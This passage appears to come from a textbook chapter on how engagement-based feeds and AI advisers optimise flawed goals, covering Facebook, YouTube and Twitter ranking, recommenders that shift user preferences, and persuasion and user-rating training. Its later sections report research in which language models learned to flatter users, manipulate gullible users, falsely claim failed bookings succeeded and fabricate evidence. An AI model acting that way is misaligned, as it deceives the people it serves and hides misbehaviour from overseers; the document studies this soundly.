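2. A model predicts how likely this user is to react to each candidate in various ways. In April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.
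3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. *Re-ranking* adjusts the order, for example by moving down posts that a classifier labels as misleading.

In symbols, the third step gives post *i* and user *u* the score

$$\text{score}(i,u)=\sum_k w_k\,\Pr(\text{reaction } k \mid i,u)$$

The weights *w*<sub>k</sub> and the re-ranking rules encode the goal. The search method affects the feed mainly through candidate generation, which determines which posts can appear. Engineers also run a slower search over versions of the whole system, in which they try a new version on some users (an A/B test) and keep it if the company's measures improve.

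Facebook's own numbers show how much depends on the weights. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describe a point system that Facebook introduced in 2018. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. (As with the engagement points in SocioHack, someone had to pick these numbers.) Suppose a feed uses them to rank three posts for one user, with these predicted probabilities:

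| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Comment | Score if a comment earns 30 | Score if a comment earns 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's dog | 30% | 6% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Local news | 10% | 8% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Attack on a politician | 4% | 5% | 4% | 1.49 | 0.49 |

The attack post ranks first if a comment earns 30 points and last if it earns five. Any value above about 10 puts it first. The score is the same even if the user comments only to call the post disgraceful.

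The feed could also show the dog post first without changing the weights. If candidate generation had not retrieved the attack post, the dog post would rank first with either weight. A re-ranking rule that halved the score of hostile posts would cut the attack post's score from 1.49 to about 0.75 and move it to the bottom.

### What happened when platforms changed the goal

YouTube originally chose its suggestions to maximise views, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos of fans talking about it before finding any tennis, and each click counted as a success. In 2012 the company switched to watch time. It said it would favour videos that increased total viewing time, including time spent on the videos people watched afterwards, and it took longer viewing as a sign that viewers were happier.

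YouTube reported in 2021 that views fell by 20% immediately after the change, but the time people spent watching rose. According to Business Insider, YouTube said watch time had grown by 50% a year since then. The new goal can't account for all of that growth, because online video was growing anyway.

Watch time was a flawed proxy too. In YouTube's 2021 account, an engineer admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Fortune (2019) reports that YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it judged partly by surveys. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video is rated four or five. Few people answer, so a second model, much like a chatbot's reward model, predicts the ratings everyone else would have given.

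Facebook's change turned out less well. In January 2018 the company announced an update to its News Feed. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, said it would do more to connect people and less to show them media to consume alone. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more out of it. According to internal documents, the company had another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

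The point system was meant to reward "meaningful social interactions". Time on the site fell, as Facebook had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. (A change in late 2017 that demoted viral videos separately cut time on the site by about 50 million hours a day, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Time Spent Falls, Daily Users Decline In North America*.) Posts from close friends and family were more trustworthy and meant more to users. But Facebook surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt their feeds had got worse.

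Publishers and politicians also adapted. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that divisive posts were spreading while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to raise its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. The feed could only rank existing posts, but its weights gave authors a reason to write angrier ones, which changed the posts it had to choose from.

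These documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed, but weaker evidence of how much the change affected politics. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, and the Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence, before the new ranking existed. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it was founded.

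Facebook's staff found a fault in the part of the score that favoured posts people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Reducing that part's influence on civic and health content cut the spread of false material in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but according to an internal memo, the company wouldn't launch the wider change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the flawed measure that the change was meant to fix.

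### Twitter's ranking compared with the latest tweets

A feed might contain many hostile posts because its user follows hostile people. To separate the effect of ranking from the effect of following, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one.

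The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, which measures how much the ratings of the latest tweets varied. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would move a tweet from the middle of the latest tweets to above 68% of them.

| Rating | Ranked tweets compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
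| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but the political tweets that the ranking selected were angrier and more partisan than the latest political tweets, and participants wanted them less. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking would have looked like a success to anyone measuring only time.

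Participants might have misread the emotions expressed in tweets, but the results were similar when GPT-4 labelled them. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users. Rating tweets one at a time also differs from scrolling past them. The comparison may miss part of the ranking's influence, since people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and some of their latest tweets then come from those accounts.

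### When people keep scrolling against their own wishes

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, even if the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

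Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness", the impulsive self reacts to the current post by moving on to the next without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay on the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

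After each post, the reflective self remains interested with probability *q*. While it is interested, a post is worth *v* on average. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W. Once the reflective self has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until the impulsive self fails to react. The expected session therefore has two parts, the posts the user wanted and the posts that followed:

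$$\text{Session length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{Benefit to the user}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, so the user wants ten posts on average. The platform can make its content more moreish without making it any better:

| Moreishness, *p* | Average session, in posts | Benefit to the user |
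|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform raises moreishness and changes nothing else, engagement rises until the user gets no benefit from the app, then drops to zero because the user quits. Sessions are therefore always longest when the user's benefit is zero. This might explain why some people use an app heavily right up to the day they delete it.

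The platform can also get 14-post sessions by making its content interesting for longer. With no moreishness and *q* at about 0.93, the user wants all 14 posts and gets a benefit of 7 instead of 1. A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two cases apart.

The things that make a video moreish can also make it worth watching. Suppose *v* rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in *p*. The user's benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero when *p* reaches about 0.9. An engagement goal would help the user at first and then harm them, as the exam-focused timetable did in the school example.

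The model leaves out much of real life. For example, people disagree about which of their own wishes are the considered ones, and an evening of silly videos may be exactly what someone wanted. But it does show that a change of motive wouldn't be enough. A charity running the same app would make the same mistake if it judged users' happiness by how long they stayed. (A chatbot trained to earn high ratings can learn to flatter its users for a similar reason.)

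### Making users easier to please

A feed can also change its users' tastes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on predicting clicks can score higher without learning anything new about its users if they become more predictable. The system might change their interests or drive away the people whose clicks are hard to predict.

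Whether the system benefits from changing what a user clicks on depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a feed shows one post a day to a user who clicks on 50% of gardening posts and 40% of angry political posts, and that seeing angry posts for a week would raise the 40% to 80%. A system that maximises today's clicks shows gardening every day. Over 30 days, however, daily gardening posts would get an average of 15 clicks and daily political posts 21.2, so a system that plans 30 days ahead shows politics. Politics gets more clicks over any period of ten days or more. The system only has to learn which sequences of posts produce more clicks, and it needs no concept of persuasion to do so.

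Krueger and colleagues tested whether short-sighted training reliably prevents this. In their simplest test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point on the current turn and raised it by a full point on the next. A program that maximises only its immediate reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did.

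The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but large populations often ended up cooperating. Copies that had happened to cooperate were scoring well when compared, so they survived. In a separate test without this selection, a short-sighted form of Q-learning settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so cooperating appeared to bring an immediate reward.

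In one experiment with a toy news recommender, showing an article always increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, those trained this way had changed their users more than equally accurate ones that were not.

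Real companies may run a similar selection process without intending to. If a company keeps whichever version of its feed has the most active users after three months, it may pick a version that changes its users, even if every version ranks posts only by the next click. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between separate copies of its environment, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked in the cooperation game but not in the news simulation.

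In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders, using simulated users whose preferences they could measure. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The long-horizon recommender pushed users strongly towards one of these tastes, while the short-sighted one pushed them the same way but much less.

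To judge these shifts, the researchers scored the items users chose by the users' preferences at the time, by their original preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained versions of each recommender to do well on all three scores, which penalised the recommenders for changing users' preferences.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences (engagement) | Score by original preferences | Score by preferences after random recommendations |
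|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing content that their original selves would have got nothing from. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, yet it left the penalised long-horizon recommender with less engagement than the ordinary short-sighted one, which a platform that sells advertising might not accept.

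The penalty needs a baseline, like the impact penalties for robots, and has similar problems. If the baseline is a person's original tastes, the feed is penalised for introducing them to jazz. A baseline of random recommendations allows tastes to develop, but random recommendations also influence people. Carroll and colleagues accept that such baselines will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

Both experiments show that an incentive to change users can exist and that some training methods produce systems that act on it. They don't show how strong the incentive is in practice, because the researchers built simulations in which changing users helped the system meet its goal.

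### How much feeds change real people

Studies of real platforms give less cause for alarm. Milli and colleagues note research finding that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many had earlier believed that YouTube led viewers step by step into extremism. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent audits found no such "rabbit holes" and only very mild narrowing of the political views on offer. Viewers mostly chose extreme videos for themselves when YouTube offered them.

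The same paper cites an experiment with "counterfactual bots", automated accounts that researchers use to estimate the recommender's effect separately from that of users' own choices. The experiment found that YouTube steered users with extreme tastes towards more moderate videos. On this evidence, what people watch reflects their own preferences more than the recommender's influence, though researchers still dispute whether YouTube's recommendations lean in one political direction.

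These audit findings apply to YouTube as it now works, and can't show what it would recommend if engagement were still its only goal. In 2019, YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In the US, the time people spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

Effects on attitudes were also small in field experiments on other platforms. Milli and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Guess and others measured how the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram affected *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own political side than about the other. Guess and others found no significant effect at any point from two weeks to three months after the experiment began.

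This doesn't contradict the Twitter results, because Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after reading each tweet, and such feelings may fade. Facebook's staff worried, among other things, that ranking would lead politicians to write angrier posts. An experiment that changes individual users' feeds can't detect this effect, because the angrier posts also reach the people whose feeds were changed. The evidence that engagement ranking selects angrier political posts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people lastingly more hostile.

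### Ranking by something other than engagement

A feed could instead rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those chosen by Twitter's ranking.

But it achieved this mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. When participants wanted two tweets equally, the researchers tried choosing the one without hostility instead of picking at random, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. A real platform has far more than 20 posts to choose from, so it might also find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

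Few people answer surveys, so Ghasemian and colleagues tried having a language model judge the content directly. They used viewing histories from US adults and reconstructed the 30 videos YouTube would have recommended at each point. Three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, then reordered these recommendations in 9,848 viewing sessions. In one prompt, the researchers asked only for a close match to the person's recent viewing. In another, they also asked for more varied topics and viewpoints and told the model to demote conspiratorial or extreme videos.

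When the prompt asked only for a match, the models' order fitted people's interests better than YouTube's but narrowed the range of political views. Two of the three models also promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos to people who had watched such videos before. The longer prompt substantially reduced this with all three models. Its order was somewhat less relevant than the simple prompt's but still more relevant than YouTube's.

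The result depends on labels that are far from perfect. The researchers' method for identifying conspiratorial or extreme videos found 88% of those that human reviewers had identified, but 38% of the videos it flagged were acceptable to the reviewers. The two main reviewers also often disagreed with each other. A platform that relied on such labels would demote many innocent creators.

News publishers may want a particular mix of subjects instead. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, tested a simple way to move towards one, using data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. For an article *i* in category *c*, the new probability that the system recommends it to user *u* is

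$$\tilde p(i\mid u)\;\propto\;\frac{\tilde p(c)}{p(c)}\;p(i\mid u)$$

where *p*(*c*) is the category's present share and p̃(*c*) is the share the publisher wants. If sport has 30% and the editors want 15%, the method halves the probability of every sports article and then rescales the total to one. A setting controls how much of the correction to apply.

Moving recommendations towards the mix of articles that editors had selected made the system slightly better at predicting clicks, while giving every category an equal share generally made it worse. The method changed individual readers' lists only modestly. With the editors' mix as the target, it reduced the lists' average distance from the target, measured by KL divergence, by at most 10%, while an older method that builds each list around the target reduced it by 87%.

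Neither of these tests showed the new rankings to users, so how much engagement they would lose is still unknown. Both tests scored a ranking partly by how well it matched what people had already clicked or watched. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, object that this rewards a system for finding what users already found and gives it no credit for finding something better that they never saw. A ranking could therefore score worse on such a test and still please people more.

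Results from live platforms suggest that demoting unwanted content can reduce engagement only slightly, or even increase it. YouTube reports that demoting sensational tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. Re-ranking may also affect attitudes more than the Facebook and Instagram experiment suggests, since Ghasemian and colleagues cite a study in which reordering a feed altered affective polarisation. But Facebook expected that a broader fix might reduce its preferred measure of engagement, and platforms have little reason to publish the results of changes they rejected because of lower engagement.

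Even a feed that gave users exactly what they wanted could harm others. YouTube acknowledges that some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, and it overrides their ratings by having human evaluators judge the quality of information. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue that designers shouldn't make such decisions alone, and that users, creators and other affected people should help choose a system's goals and decide how to test it, instead of only supplying clicks and survey answers.

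Those people will often want different things. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, give the example of a music service that could earn more by recommending popular songs, while lesser-known artists need it to recommend theirs. If those artists took part in the design process, they could argue for a different ranking, but every recommendation they gained would still displace another song.

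## Why AI advisers suggest harmful strategies

An AI adviser composes its own recommendations, whereas a social media feed can recommend only what somebody has already posted. The adviser could give an enormous number of different answers to a firm that asks how to raise profits, or to a person who asks whether to quit a job. Some would hurt customers, bystanders or the person asking, but may still score well if the adviser's objective is profit or the user's approval.

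### The unethical optimization principle

In 2018 a British newspaper reported that several car insurers quoted noticeably higher prices to a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith than to one called John Smith, with every other detail the same. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) use this case in *An unethical optimization principle* to illustrate what can happen when a system searches many strategies for the most profitable one.

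They call a strategy unethical if people may later punish the firm for using it, for example with a fine or a boycott. The true return from strategy *s* is

$$T(s) = A(s) - C(s) + Q(s)$$

Here A is the system's estimated return, C is the expected cost of punishment (zero for ethical strategies) and Q is any other error in the estimate. The system maximises A, which ignores C. According to the principle, this makes it disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy, unless its objective includes a large enough penalty for the risk of punishment.

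The argument assumes that ethical and unethical strategies would have the same average return after subtracting C, the cost to the firm of any punishment. Before C is subtracted, the average return of unethical strategies must therefore appear higher by the average size of C. Their apparent returns also vary more, because C differs between strategies. Beale and colleagues write Δ for the extra average return and 1 + γ for the ratio of the spread of unethical returns to the spread of ethical ones.

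If a share η of the strategies is unethical, and the system picks an unethical one with probability *p*<sub>U</sub>, the *unethical odds ratio* is

$$\Upsilon = \frac{p_U}{1-p_U} \div \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

A ratio of 1 means the system is no worse than a random pick. If 5% of strategies are unethical and the ratio is 10, the system picks an unethical one about a third of the time. The theorem gives the ratio's limit as the system tests more and more strategies, each drawn independently at random.

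| Distribution of returns | Limit of the unethical odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Normal | Infinite if Δ or γ is above zero |
| Exponential or log-normal | Infinite if γ is above zero |
| Fat-tailed (Pareto or Student's *t*), with tail index ν | (1 + γ)<sup>ν</sup> |

An infinite limit means that the system almost certainly picks an unethical strategy in the end, however small their share.

### Ten thousand strategies

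Beale and colleagues' 2019 preprint of the paper includes a simulation of 10,000 strategies, of which 1,000 are unethical. The table shows how often the best-looking strategy was unethical. The extra return is measured in standard deviations of the ethical strategies' returns in the case where those returns are normally distributed. The fat-tailed case uses a *t* distribution with 12 degrees of freedom.

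| Advantage of unethical strategies | Normal returns | Fat-tailed returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Higher average (Δ = 0.5) | 41.4% | 20.4% |
| Wider spread (γ = 0.2) | 54.0% | 33.7% |
| Both | 86.8% | 50.1% |

The odds ratios in the last row are about 59 and 9. The first comes from comparing how many strategies of each kind beat a very high return, such as one 3.69 standard deviations above the ethical average. Only about one of the 9,000 ethical strategies beats that return. About 1 in 256 unethical strategies beat it, because it is only 2.66 of their own standard deviations above their own average. So roughly four unethical strategies beat it for each ethical one, although ethical strategies are nine times as common. The advantage grows further out in the tail, so a wider search makes an unethical choice more likely.

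Fat tails weaken the effect because they make extreme returns more common. An ethical strategy with an extremely high return can then beat all the unethical ones, and a small advantage for unethical strategies matters less.

### When the principle fails

With fat-tailed returns and γ at zero, the odds ratio tends to 1, so the effect disappears. Correlation between strategies' returns also weakens the effect, because 10,000 correlated strategies provide far fewer than 10,000 independent chances to find an extreme return. A language model also doesn't draw its suggestions at random, and may rarely propose the worst strategies.

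The premise that dishonesty is profitable can also be false. If dishonest strategies lose money even before anyone punishes them, a system that estimates returns accurately will avoid them. *MemeEconomy* (2026) describes a simulated market in which ethical agents earned more. Even so, ten language models chose harmful content 14.8 percentage points more often on average when their instructions made economic survival depend on their results. The models seem to have overestimated what harmful content would earn. The principle concerns *apparent* returns, so a system can choose dishonest strategies because it wrongly estimates that they are profitable.

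A bigger problem with using the principle is that its definition of "unethical" leaves out harm that nobody punishes. The delivery van's fastest route would count as ethical if the 200 households it disturbs couldn't do anything about it. Even when punishment is possible, its expected cost may be smaller than the profit, for example when few residents claim damages.

Beale and colleagues suggest sampling the available strategies, ranking them by apparent return and having people inspect the top of the list, because unethical strategies are likely to be concentrated there. This is their most useful advice, and it doesn't depend on knowing the shape of the tails.

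### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The developer of a chatbot that advises the public may train it partly on whether users like its answers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

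OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

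OpenAI didn't give the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher combined score as long as ratings carry less than a third of the total weight. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher.

OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. The new version did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and launched it because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were poor evidence because they included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had just started using as a reward signal.

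The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it can't establish how much each change contributed, because the update combined them all.

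### Training on user ratings

Months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had tested what happens when a model trains mainly on user ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to simulated users while another language model rated its answers on each user's behalf. They then trained it using the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

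Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations that resembled therapy, the model encouraged users to drink, gamble or steal if they wanted to. It praised one pharmacist's plan to sell medication from work to buy lottery tickets. When a booking system failed, the model told users the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and gave better ratings when they weren't told about it.

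At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only some users did, and those users had profiles that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose a harmful answer raises a susceptible user's rating by three points and lowers anyone else's by three. A model that can't tell users apart gains from such answers only if most users are susceptible, but a model that can tell them apart can give harmful answers only to susceptible users, and so gains however few there are. The clue it uses can be unrelated to gullibility. In one test, the only clue was that susceptible users liked red instead of blue, and the model learned to use it. In another, both groups opened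 with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but the model scored better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so it looked safer than it was.
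- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. One version of this filter judged conversations by a written list of principles. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task the model stopped lying and started talking users out of booking at all, which the filter often failed to catch.

The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people. The booking system always failed, and in one set of conversations, users who took up a harmful habit had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. Williams and colleagues accept that these features are unrealistic. The GPT-4o episode supports part of their case, since real users' ratings seem to have favoured agreeable answers. However, OpenAI didn't report that the model singled out susceptible people.

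### Models tuned to win customers, votes and attention

A business may care more about whether customers respond to an answer than whether its staff like it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write the winning version. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions.

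The table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is against the same model before training, so 50% would be a draw. GPT-4o judged whether each message contained false claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
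| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. One post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the reported figure was 78.

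The paper's headline numbers make the effect sound larger than it is. The "188.6% more disinformation" is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, while Llama's posts became more accurate. Some of the headline numbers also combine results from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in the run that produced that gain.

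The measurement is also unreliable at such low rates. When people checked 20 of the judgements about social media posts, they disagreed with GPT-4o on one post it had flagged and one of the ten it had cleared. Ten cleared posts are too few to estimate how many false claims it misses. But if close to one in ten cleared posts contains a false claim, GPT-4o missed more false claims than it caught.

El and Zou tested part of their result on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that training made the descriptions more persuasive to real people as well as to simulated customers, but it doesn't show that false claims caused the gain.

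They also repeated the training with a second simulated audience, described by facts such as age and income instead of short biographies. The models again became more persuasive, but the rise in false claims depended on the audience and the task. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, while disinformation in elections didn't change. On social media, disinformation rose in only one of four runs.

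In the closest study to an independent replication, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect. They trained small models to act as the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and rewarded them for how far a simulated juror moved towards conviction. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence is easier to identify than in an open-ended sales pitch. With a juror who started out 10% convinced, training increased the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

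Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. The models became worse at recognising invented claims as false during training, even when researchers asked them outside the role of prosecutor.

False claims can also appear without any such tuning. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing businesses in a simulation and classified 12.6% as misaligned. Most of these contained false factual claims, and agents were more likely to send them when stock was low. Only one person checked the classifier's labels, so the exact rate is uncertain.

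### Ratings given in hindsight

One remedy is to ask people to rate advice after they have seen how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see each product's features, and the simulated customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when a suitable product was available for £400 scored 0.8.

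When customers rated the chatbot immediately, training raised their satisfaction but pushed their true score below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned, for example, to say that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. In hindsight training, customers rated the chatbot only after a language model had simulated what happened after the purchase. Satisfaction and the true score then both rose. Liang and colleagues report that hindsight training also improved both measures in a study with human participants.

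This can help even if the simulated outcomes are imperfect. The simulator can run without access to what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the future sound better than it will be.

A buyer discovers a television's resolution soon after switching it on, but the results of career advice may take years to appear, and a simulator may be unable to predict them. Hindsight also corrects only the rater's own mistakes, so a seller whose misleading advertisement brought in more money might rate the advice behind it even higher after seeing the profits.

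### A price on harm

Explicit penalties can make the reward reflect harm to people who never give a rating. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy, such as fabrication or threats, that a judging model found in a case. This cut the average number of such strategies by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. But the shift in the juror's belief, which measures persuasiveness, grew by only 27% and 26% over training, compared with 76% and 132% when they rewarded persuasion alone.

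A large enough gain can outweigh any weighted penalty, including this one. The penalty applies once to each *kind* of strategy, so a second fabrication in the same case does not increase it. That may be one reason why the penalty reduced distortion less than it reduced coercion. The same judging model set the penalties and measured the improvement, so some of the apparent progress could be misconduct that it failed to detect.

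Combining the penalty with written guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's examples of honest persuasion worked better, reducing misaligned strategies by 72% and 61%. Teaching the models to recognise fabrications did not help by itself. They became almost perfect at it but used misaligned strategies about as often as before.

### Written principles

Principles are the easiest remedy to add, but also the easiest for further training to override. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, instructions that defined acceptable and unacceptable strategies reduced misaligned ones by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one before persuasion training began, but the benefit faded as training went on. The models identified the prohibited strategies in their written reasoning, but still used them in their arguments. Similarly, OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy when the company released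 the GPT-4o update.

Instructions can work much better when no training counteracts them. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 conversations designed to reveal sycophancy. With an ordinary prompt, failure rates ran from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight failed about half the time or more. Telling the models to put accuracy first cut Gemini's rate to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%.

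The same prompt made the models colder. In another 110 conversations, where the user deserved some reassurance or agreement, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%.

### Flattery in 2026

Recent models look much better on older tests than on *FIGS*. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four models showed no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, method and question type. The questions checked for obvious faults, such as accepting a false premise or retracting a correct answer under pressure. The paper concludes that these tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish recent models from one another, and switches to a test of subtler flattery.

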